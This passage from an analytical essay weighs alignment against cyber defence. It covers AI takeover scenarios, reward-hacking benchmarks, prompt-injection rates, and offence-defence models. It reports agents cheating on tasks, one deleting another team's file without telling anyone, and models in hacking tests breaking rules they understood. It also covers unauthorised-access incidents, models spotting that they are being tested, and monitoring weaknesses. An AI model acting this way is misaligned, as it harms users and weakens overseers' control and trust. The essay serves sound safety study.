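The arguments from coverage and context concern criminals and confused agents. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo reposted for discussion, considers a harder case, in which the attacker is the strongest AI in the world. Buterin expects superhuman AI to come later than 2027, but he leaves the date aside and criticises the scenario's account of what follows. In it, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were, yet medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029.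 Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters to protect against a biological attack.

He gives three conditions for such defences to work:

- The leading AI does not control everyone who runs physical security around the world.
- It cannot hack all the other countries' or cities' defences and disable them at once.
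- It does not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

The second condition is about cyber defence. Buterin thinks security favours the defender in the long run, though many people would say the condition is hopeless. He admits that his view is more optimistic than the mainstream one among very smart people in the field.

He reasons that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find plenty of flaws. If everybody has one, developers will run it on their code before each release and fix whatever it finds, so an attacker with the same tool will find nothing. He still expects two kinds of flaw to survive. Some arise because it is hard to say exactly what people want a program to do, and others will remain in unimportant software, where companies would rather add features than improve security. He argues that neither kind would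 let an attacker take full control of "the thing keeping us alive".

The scenario has 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He also argues that if all those copies could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be a good deal weaker than the scenario assumes. His other evidence, a falling number of bugs per thousand lines of code, is weak because it comes from a survey that he had an AI model compile.

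A developer's tool has to find almost every serious flaw in a program, while an attacker's tool needs to find only one that the developer missed. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and the developer's tool catches each with a probability of 99%. If the attacker's tool is equally good but misses different flaws, the attacker has a 39% chance of finding at least one of those left over. If both tools catch 99.9%, the chance falls to about 5%. It would be lower still if both sides had the same tool and so missed the same flaws, as Buterin describes. Schneier, however, expects newer models to attack software that older models wrote. Developers would then have to recheck old code with every new model, and users would have to install the patches.

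Kokotajlo objects that Buterin wants people to have loyal AI to help them see through a superhuman manipulator, but in the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity loses, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also sees no contradiction in the cures for cancer and ageing, because he imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that misaligned systems develop nearly all the new technologies. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining who builds the defensive tools and when.

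Buterin accepts in the 2025 essay that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that in the worst case, somebody discovers a "magic leap", quickly finds all the other improvements before anyone else, and takes over everything. So he wants AI capabilities to spread, and distrusts the plan of building one aligned AI and making sure it wins the race, because nobody could resist that AI if its alignment turned out to be faulty. Kokotajlo agrees that there are alternatives to a single dominant AI, but he favours international control of AI development.

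Buterin's argument thus depends on some alignment work succeeding, since people must be able to trust at least one of the strong AIs that defend them. He says that alignment work is still good. Crowdfund Insider reports that in September 2026 he was still confident about cybersecurity in the long term and saw the transition as the main problem.

### Secure foundations first

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, argued about a decade ago, when few people thought of AI as a hacker, that the world should make this transition before advanced AI arrives. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory successfully confines the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the paper takes to mean an AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks). Knowledge of how to build one spreads anyway, and somebody else builds another and releases it. The only limits on that AGI are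 the rules that other computer systems enforce, such as who may log in or move money, and those rules are only as secure as the machines they run on.

They add that today's cyberattacks are a small subset of those an AGI could carry out. A world safe against AGI would therefore also be safe against today's hackers, which ours is not.

Most of the techniques they recommend date from the 1960s and 1970s. On an ordinary computer, a program usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a hijacked calendar program can read that person's letters. Under *capability-based security*, a program needs a separate, unforgeable token for each thing it uses. If Equifax's portal had held tokens only for the records it needed, the intruders could not have used it to open the file where they found the passwords.

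Limited permissions are useful against an AI whose intentions nobody can check. Peterson and colleagues do not rely on them alone, however. They borrow from economics the problem of a principal, such as an employer, who wants somebody else to act in the principal's interest. The principal has six techniques:

- selecting whom to trust
- inspecting their internal workings
- limiting their permissions
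- explaining the request clearly
- rewarding cooperation
- monitoring the results

Each of these techniques makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, limited permissions cannot stop someone from misusing access that their job requires, but rewards and monitoring may. When the subordinate is an AI agent, several of these techniques amount to alignment, since developers also inspect models, specify tasks and reward good behaviour in training.

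Peterson and colleagues oppose trying to give one dominant AI the right ultimate goal. They argue that this makes safety depend on settling questions that have divided people for thousands of years. Deciding which program may open which file requires no moral philosophy. But aiming for an agent that does what its developers and users intend also requires little, so the objection applies only to the most ambitious kind of alignment.

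They also predicted attack software that would discover new zero-days while in contact with its target. They expected it to come before AGI and thought existing systems would not survive it. Recent agents come close to this, but most of the world's computers still run on the same underlying systems.

Peterson and colleagues themselves doubt that people will act in time. A multi-trillion-dollar industry is built on insecure foundations, and replacing them would mean rebuilding nearly everything. Young companies have more urgent worries than security, and attackers prefer bigger targets. Once a company is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues expect that even a disastrous breach would mostly bring more money for the usual methods, because nobody wants to try something unusual in an emergency. Idaho National Laboratory,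 a US government research centre, notes similar incentives in the sectors most exposed to sabotage, which are energy, water, transport, healthcare and finance. Staying connected is cheap and increases their profits, while security is expensive and does not.

### Defence in place of controls

Schneier goes furthest. In Foreign Policy he calls every attempt at control "futile", including giving models only to selected users, restricting exports of models and chips, blocking certain questions, requiring kill switches and pausing research. Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most do not affect a model that somebody runs at home. They also hamper defenders. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the American companies' best models refused to help. Schneier sees no way to enable defence without also enabling attack, so he wants defenders to have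 the best AI and the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this worry. They argue that if developers make their models useless for finding flaws in critical software, determined attackers can train their own, so the restriction hurts only defenders. Some companies also have a commercial interest in this argument. After the break-in, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 40 member organisations promise to share open tools for defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open-source models.

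"Futile" seems too strong, because controls that delay attackers by a few months give defenders that much more time, and Narayanan and Kapoor say alignment makes hacking harder for casual attackers. Even Zhuo and colleagues, who have little faith in safeguards, propose some. They want defenders to train AI agents as hackers, since an agent that carries out attacks can show which flaws an attacker would use. But they would restrict the release of each version according to its skill. The agents would work only in *cyber ranges*, which are isolated replicas of real systems, and their logs would help train other agents that can only detect and repair. Zhuo and colleagues admit that keeping such skills out of attackers' hands would be even harder than developing them. The isolation could also fail, as it did when OpenAI wrongly believed that it had isolated its agents.

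Most of the measures Schneier dismisses restrict access to models rather than align them. Export rules and blocked questions determine who can use a model and for what, but they do not change what an agent does when its task turns out to be hard. Schneier is as worried as anyone about that. He compares the models to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher did not expect, and thinks this will always be possible because nobody can state a goal completely in human language. The AI he wants on the defending side would have the same problem. If a hospital told it to prevent all unauthorised logins, it might lock out the doctors. His case against restricting access may still be right, but it gives defenders no reason to do without alignment, and they would be among the first harmed by its absence.

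### Why each protection needs the other

The layered view, that both protections are necessary, avoids this difficulty. It is the best reading of Buterin and of Peterson and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they are not against alignment. The case for this view goes beyond the general advantage of two barriers over one, because each protection can fail when the other is missing.

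Even well-aligned models need cyber defence, because thieves who copy a model can retrain it, and the owner cannot recall the copy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have dangerous models and that thieves have an independent 10% chance of stealing from each company every year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, within a year and 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%, within three years.

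An intruder may be able to misuse an aligned agent without stealing the model. An aligned agent does what its user intends, but it relies on the surrounding system to establish who the user is. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may get the same help as the real user, at least until a request looks suspicious.

Defence needs alignment because AI does more and more of the defending. To be useful, an AI defender may have to read source code, watch network traffic, install patches and shut off suspicious accounts. These are the permissions an intruder would most want, so giving them to a misaligned system amounts to letting an intruder in. Buterin similarly fears that a powerful AI could subvert centralised surveillance, which people sometimes propose as a way to catch dangerous actors, and use it to attack. He would rather make potential victims harder to harm.

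Organisations can reduce this dependence by dividing the work. One agent could write a patch, a second agent, built by another developer, could test it, and a person could decide whether to install it. No single system could then do much damage unnoticed, unless the two agents shared a fault or cooperated. But every check takes time, and the attacker may be working at machine speed. A security team with good reason to trust its AI can drop some of the checks, so better alignment would speed up its defence.

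Alignment and cyber defence depend on each other, which can help or harm. Companies with good security keep control of their aligned models, which can then help them and everyone else write safer software. If a company's security is poor, it loses its models to people who use them to break into other places. This is a reason to start improving security early, while human experts can still check the security work that AI does for them.

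None of these arguments shows that the defences will be ready in time. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) expects that defence will probably win eventually, especially in systems that are easy to patch and verify, such as phones, web browsers and the major internet services. But cars, electrical transformers, fridges and lampposts are also on the internet, and banks and airlines depend on old networked systems. Not all of these will be patched quickly enough, and the result may be a few years of constant hacks. CSIS's estimate of a few months looks optimistic by comparison. Idaho National Laboratory says that fighting attackers in the digital domain only sustains the problem, at a cost that grows ever faster.

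Somebody can therefore believe that defence is necessary but that the world will fail to provide it, which is a reason to want slower AI development whatever they think of alignment. Buterin does want slower development, and thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky again in thirty. The least intrusive way he can think of to slow it is a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware. Inspectors would need ways to verify what that hardware is doing, and many of the techniques for this would also make computers more secure. Schneier would reply that nobody will get the necessary countries to agree.

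A weakness of the layered view is that it does not say where the next million dollars should go. Applying the risk analysts' formula to several sources of attack at once gives a rough guide. With *aᵢ* attempts from source *i*, damage *dᵢ* from each success and, for simplicity, one success rate *s* for every attacker,

expected harm = s × (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …).

Lowering *s* by 10% lowers the harm by 10%, whoever the attackers are. Making rogue agents' attempts 10% rarer lowers only their share of the harm by 10%. If criminals cause 99% of a hospital's expected losses and rogue agents 1%, the improvement in defence reduces those losses a hundred times as much as the improvement in alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover would be so damaging that rogue AI accounts for nearly all the expected harm. In that case, the two improvements reduce harm by about the same amount, and the choice depends on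 which is easier to achieve.

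## How far alignment can be relied on as a security measure

For alignment to be enough on its own, aligned models would have to attack so rarely that nobody needed to prepare for it, and every model able to do serious damage would have to be aligned. Researchers gathered evidence on both conditions in 2026, although most of it relates to hacking only indirectly.

### How often agents cheat

The most detailed public comparison comes from Gray Swan (2026), a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers to test AI systems. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December, includes a test of *reward hacking*, or exploiting a weakness in how a task is scored to get a good result without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking need not involve breaking into anything.

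*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents cheat. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

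| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so capable agents need not cheat often. The rate for Anthropic's models fell by more than two thirds between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

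The individual figures are rough. For Opus 5.5, the statistical uncertainty ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be one run. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and decides what to publish, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives very different numbers. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Opus 5.5 has the lowest cheating rate on it, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, and Grok reaches 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the cheating. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller study with four scenarios, also found that behaviour depended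 heavily on the prompt's wording. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the test and the prompt, and the 0.8% is GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Gray Swan's scenarios and prompts.

### From cheating to hacking

The agent that deleted another team's file did some damage but did not gain access to anything, so a cheating rate is a poor estimate of a hacking rate. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warns developers more generally that a safety test should measure the behaviour people want to prevent.

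Real break-ins seem to be far rarer than cheating, but it is hard to say how much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases of unauthorised access in a search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did), or one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and without it a model could hardly have reached anyone else's system. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the model might have been online found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. Neither figure measures how often an agent doing ordinary work would hack somebody if that were the easiest way to finish.

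Cheating is still relevant because a model can break into a system as a forbidden shortcut to completing its task. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment. Gray Swan draws a similar connection, which Cawley (2026) states in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

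Some more direct evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model read the record of each test and marked violations. It may miss some, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

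Every leading model that AISI tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Clearer rules would not have been enough in these cases, because the models already understood the existing ones.

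### Small rates over many runs

Even a low failure rate produces failures if people run an agent often enough. The formula for an attacker trying many machines also applies to an agent's runs. If each of N independent runs fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the expected number of failures is N × p. At Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8%, a company that runs an agent 1,000 times should expect about 8 failures. The chance of no failures in those 1,000 runs is about 1 in 3,000, and at least one failure becomes more likely than not after 87 runs.

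| Failure rate per run | Expected failures in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 99.97% | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 1% |

These would be the kind of failures Gray Swan tests for, and most would be more like the deleted file than a break-in. But the same arithmetic applies to break-ins, whatever their rate turns out to be.

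The assumption of independence is doubtful, because all the runs use the same model. Suppose the model always cheats on one kind of task and never on any other, and 8 customers in 1,000 set only that kind. If every customer runs 1,000 tasks, the average is still 8 failures per customer, but 992 customers see none and the other 8 see 1,000 each. Most users are then safer than the formula suggests, but the failures happen in clusters, which for hacking means many agents attacking at once. Agents may also influence one another, as when roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face.

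Alignment is harder to rely on when there is an adversary, since someone who wants an agent to fail will look for inputs that make it fail. Gray Swan also tests how well models resist prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google's newest models were among the best on this test but cheat more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so resisting prompt injection evidently does not guarantee that a model is reliable in other ways.

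Proponents of alignment can reply that the calculation treats the failure rate p as fixed, while alignment research aims to reduce it. If an agent's failures all come from one learned disposition, such as treating a high score as the goal, removing that disposition would eliminate nearly all of them and could cut the rate by several orders of magnitude. Patching software rarely brings such a large gain because each patch usually fixes one flaw.

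Gray Swan's results give some reason to take this seriously, since companies using broadly similar methods already differ by a factor of nearly 80. But nobody has yet measured a drop of the required size. To have only a 1% chance of any failure in 1,000 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, 800 times lower than its measured rate. AISI also warns that the consequences could get worse even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect.

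### What METR made of Anthropic's case

A company knows more about its own models than any outside tester can learn from 25 scenarios, and Anthropic has set out at length why it thinks its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. The argument has several steps:

- The models probably have little ability to do harm covertly.
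- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe hidden misalignment that shows up in all sorts of situations is very unlikely.
- Hidden misalignment that appears only in particular contexts would also do little harm on average.
- If any of this is wrong, other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Those other safeguards include monitoring, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and protection of the model's files against theft. Most of that is cyber defence, so Anthropic does not rely on alignment alone. It considers the safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is hidden and pervasive, which is when it would need them most.

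METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

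Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test any models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. The review also assessed the risk of catastrophe at one company, which leaves out lesser harms such as a model hacking a hospital.

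The reason for METR's agreement matters more to the alignment-only view than the agreement itself, because safety that comes from limited ability disappears as ability grows. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, making it the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. METR did not assess Astra, but its July reassurance about Anthropic's models would be much harder to give about a model with these skills.

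Both companies also worry about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its failure rate can be zero in tests and high in real use, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the difference. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

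### How far behind the open models are

How much hacking perfect reliability at OpenAI and Anthropic would prevent depends on how good the other available models are, particularly open-weight ones.

AISI found that the cyber skills of DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro were comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the more recent jumps in ability of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if the five-month lag had held, an open-weight model would have matched it around September.

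Schneier's opinion that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranks with its American competitors supports the same conclusion, but it is more a judgement of general ability than a measurement of hacking skill. He also relied on the experiment by the security company Aisle, whose results need some explanation.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle reports giving small, cheap models the code in which Mythos had found its best-known vulnerabilities. All eight models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). An open model using 5.1 billion parameters worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. The ranking of models changed completely from task to task, which Aisle takes to mean that no single model is best at security.

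The main objection is that Aisle had already done the hardest part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Aisle gave the models detailed context, including which code to look at and what sort of vulnerability to look for. Mythos had to find the flaws without such help. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant compared this to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. The same participant counted 18 correct detections out of 18 but also 12 false alarms out of 18, and asked whether the small models could write a working exploit.

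The false alarms matter a great deal when someone has to search a whole program. A program might have 100,000 functions (separate pieces of code), 100 of which contain a serious flaw. A model that caught every flaw but also flagged two thirds of the sound functions would produce 66,700 reports, and only one in 667 would be right. An attacker could automate the checking by trying to exploit each suspected flaw, but that takes skill at exploiting flaws, which Aisle's experiment did not demonstrate.

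Aisle has been searching live software since mid-2025, well before Anthropic announced Mythos, and reports finding 15 officially catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. So a good harness can do at least some of the searching that the experiment left out. Aisle sells such a system, so it has an interest in showing that the model matters less than the harness. The experiment is good evidence that small models can recognise a serious flaw when somebody points them at it, but it only weakly supports the claim that an attacker could replace Mythos with one of them.

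Open-weight models also appear to be less well aligned. On Gray Swan's test, the best of the four open-weight models cheated 16.6% of the time, about 20 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says that a company hosting such a model itself would want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in. Built-in alignment would reduce accidents at honest companies, but it would do much less to stop criminals.

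### Training as security added late

Security engineers have long complained that companies build a product first and secure it afterwards. Developers make AI models in a similar order. A model first learns general skills from text, including skills useful for hacking, and much of the training meant to make it behave comes later. Developers then test the model, train against any bad behaviour they find, and test again. Like patching, this process deals most reliably with failures that somebody has found.

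In some ways safety training is better than cyber defence. A patch normally fixes one flaw in one program, whereas training on a few thousand examples can change how a model behaves in situations that no example covered. A company that hosts its own model can also replace it for every customer at once, without waiting for system administrators to install anything.

An engineer can read a patch and see what it changes, but nobody can yet read the result of training that way. Developers have to infer it from tests, which may reveal little if they resemble the training too closely. If a company trains a model to resist a particular temptation and then tests it on the same one, a perfect score may show only that the model resists that temptation. OpenAI had to address this in September, when it revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra to clarify which alignment tests it built after training. The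 revision also clarifies how one *honeypot*, a test that tempts the model to misbehave, relates to both the training and the Hugging Face incident.

Alignment training also has to be repeated for each new model, and the results may not carry over. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. By contrast, a server patched against a flaw normally stays protected from it, even if the next attacker is much cleverer.

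### Evidence that would justify relying on alignment

If testers see no break-in attempts in n independent runs of an agent, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 5%. Showing that the agent attempts a break-in less than once in a million runs would therefore take about three million runs without an attempt, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million.

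Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that such numbers are achievable, but most of those runs gave the model neither an opportunity nor a motive to hack. A run counts as evidence only if a break-in would be possible and useful, the intended route is blocked, and the model believes the situation is real. Gray Swan's scenarios give the model a reason to hack, but there are only 25 of them. Somebody also has to notice every failure, and Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts that contained one of the four incidents.

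Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because a model might recognise that it is being tested. Developers would also need a way to detect a bad disposition that does not show in behaviour, and evidence that the method works. A blind trial could provide that evidence. One team would train some models to hide a willingness to hack, mix them with normal models, and ask a second team to pick them out. If the second team found nearly all of them, and continued to do so as the models became more capable, its verdict on a new model would be strong evidence. METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk concerns this ability to detect hidden dispositions.

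Outsiders would need to be able to check the results. METR did its review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future. A review would be much stronger evidence than the one in October if the evaluators could run their own tests and the company could not veto publication.

A company could meet all these standards and have good reason to trust its own agents with fewer checks. Relying on alignment to protect the whole world would require different evidence, either that nobody else can obtain a model capable of serious harm or that aligned models will reliably stop anyone who does. A widening gap between the best models and the open-weight ones would help to show this, but AISI found that the gap was narrowing up to early 2026.

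## Whether growing AI capability favours attackers or defenders: the models

If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the best ones, attackers and defenders will have broadly similar AI, and much will depend on which side benefits more from it. Researchers discuss this in terms of the *offence-defence balance*, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI may change this balance in ways that are significant and hard to measure. Mathematical models help show which measurements are worth making, though they cannot replace them.

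### A pool of flaws that can run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For attacks that use unknown software flaws, they concluded that extra investment tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. They compared this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good, because an invader can go round it, but a complete wall is far more than twice as useful.

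In their model, an attacker and a defender search the same software, and the attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The model rests on three assumptions: what one side finds is unrelated to what the other finds, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws are left. If there are N flaws, the attacker finds a share *a* of them, and the defender finds and fixes a share *d*, then

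flaws open to attack = N × a × (1 − d).

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and the two sides are always equally good at finding them.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | About 1 |

When both sides find 10% of the flaws, the defender's work makes little difference because it removes only one of the ten flaws the attacker finds. The number of open flaws peaks at 25, when each side finds half. It then falls because the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker alone to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better AI tools as equivalent to more investment by both sides, so better tools would move both sides down the table.

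This pattern does not hold in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the attacker's advantage over missile defences to grow as both sides add missiles, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship probably cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. Software is different because it has a finite number of flaws and a fix closes a flaw completely.

Even at 99%, though, the defender still has one open flaw on average, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − 0.99 × 0.01)^100, or about 63%. A company worried about ordinary theft would welcome going from 25 open flaws to one, but someone worried about an AI takeover may think that one flaw in the wrong program is enough. To get the chance of an open flaw below 10% against an attacker who finds everything, the defender would have to find about 99.9% of the flaws.

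The formula also counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, but somebody still has to install the fix. If users install only 70% of the fixes, about 30 flaws stay open on the average machine, and finding the last 1% of flaws would barely change that. The same average could also arise if 70% of machines had every fix and the other 30% had none, which would leave 99 open flaws on each unpatched machine.

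### Unequal attackers and overlapping tools

The example assumes that both sides are equally skilled, which overstates the skill of many defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on the cyber offence-defence balance, argues that AI could end the shortage of skilled attackers that has protected organisations with lagging security, perhaps before those organisations have adopted AI themselves. Zhuo and colleagues argue the same. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender 10%, 81 of the 100 are known only to the attacker.

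Lagging organisations get some help from others. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing a program as one defender, so a clinic that uses a popular operating system benefits when the system's maker searches for flaws. But the clinic alone has to secure its passwords and settings, and any software written specially for it.

In this model, a vastly superior attacker gains little once the defender is good. If the defender has fixed 99 of 100 flaws, even a perfect attacker can find only the remaining one. Yudkowsky would not be reassured, since the builder in his password story never thought of timing. A superior attacker might likewise recognise 1,000 flaws in a program where the defender's tools recognise only 100. If the defender fixed 99 of those 100, 901 flaws would still be open.

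The outcome also depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagines a stronger defender that deals with a million vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and a weaker attacker that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a common pool, the attacker wins if any of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. Even if that million were 99.9% of the pool, the attacker would have one usable method on average. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker has no usable method.

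Garfinkel and Dafoe think that the flaws found by highly optimised tools might overlap more than those found by human researchers, which would help defenders. If an attacker and a defender each find half of 100 flaws and the defender fixes its half, the attacker can still exploit about 25 when their discoveries are independent, none when they are identical, and 50 when they don't overlap. Buterin's optimism about giving everyone the same bug-finder depends on the overlap being nearly complete.

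### New code and the queue for repairs

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of flaws that shrinks as people find or remove them and grows as developers release new code. Discovery would eventually empty the pool if developers stopped releasing code, but while they continue, the pressure from discovery continues indefinitely, and the limit becomes how many flaws an organisation can repair.

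Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month and the defender finds 10% of the hidden flaws each month. The number of hidden flaws settles at 100, when the defender finds as many each month as developers add. If AI raises the discovery rate to 50% a month, that number eventually falls to 20, which is much safer. But during the fall, the repair team receives 80 flaws on top of the usual 10 a month, most of them in the first two months. A team that can repair 12 a month needs more than three years to catch up. If AI-written code also doubles the number of new flaws to 20 a month, the team never catches up unless AI speeds up its repairs too.

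Whether a backlog of unrepaired flaws is worse than leaving them undiscovered depends on who else knows about them. In Faghani's model, only known, unrepaired flaws add to the danger, so faster discovery is almost bound to look harmful when repairs fall behind. But real attackers also search for flaws themselves, and may already be using one that the defender has just discovered.

Faghani also simulated a network of 260 systems dominated by a few hubs, with discovery at eight times the normal speed. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60% gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. These figures seem to conflict with the paper's abstract, which suggests that separating systems can be more effective than faster repair in such networks. Faghani did not fit the simulation to a real organisation, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

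Even if patching speeds up enough, defenders can still discover flaws too slowly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that attract attackers, who in turn attract more attackers. In this model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws. It must also grow more slowly than defenders patch flaws, after allowing for the capacity that new flaws use up.

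| Rate | Before AI | After AI doubles both sides' capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite |

Spare patching capacity rises sixfold because total capacity doubles from 1 to 2 while new flaws still arrive at a rate of 0.8. Attackers benefit from a similar effect because they attract others twice as fast but leave at the same rate as before. Discovery only doubles, so attackers overtake it.

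The average becomes infinite because the model lets the number of attackers grow without limit around the few flaws that defenders take longest to deal with. Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which attackers gradually lose interest. They chose the rates for illustration, so the infinite average is not a forecast. With the same rates, the average would have stayed finite if defenders had improved by slightly more than 2.2 times instead of exactly 2. The example does show that equal progress on both sides can change security, because the slower of discovery and patching sets the limit.

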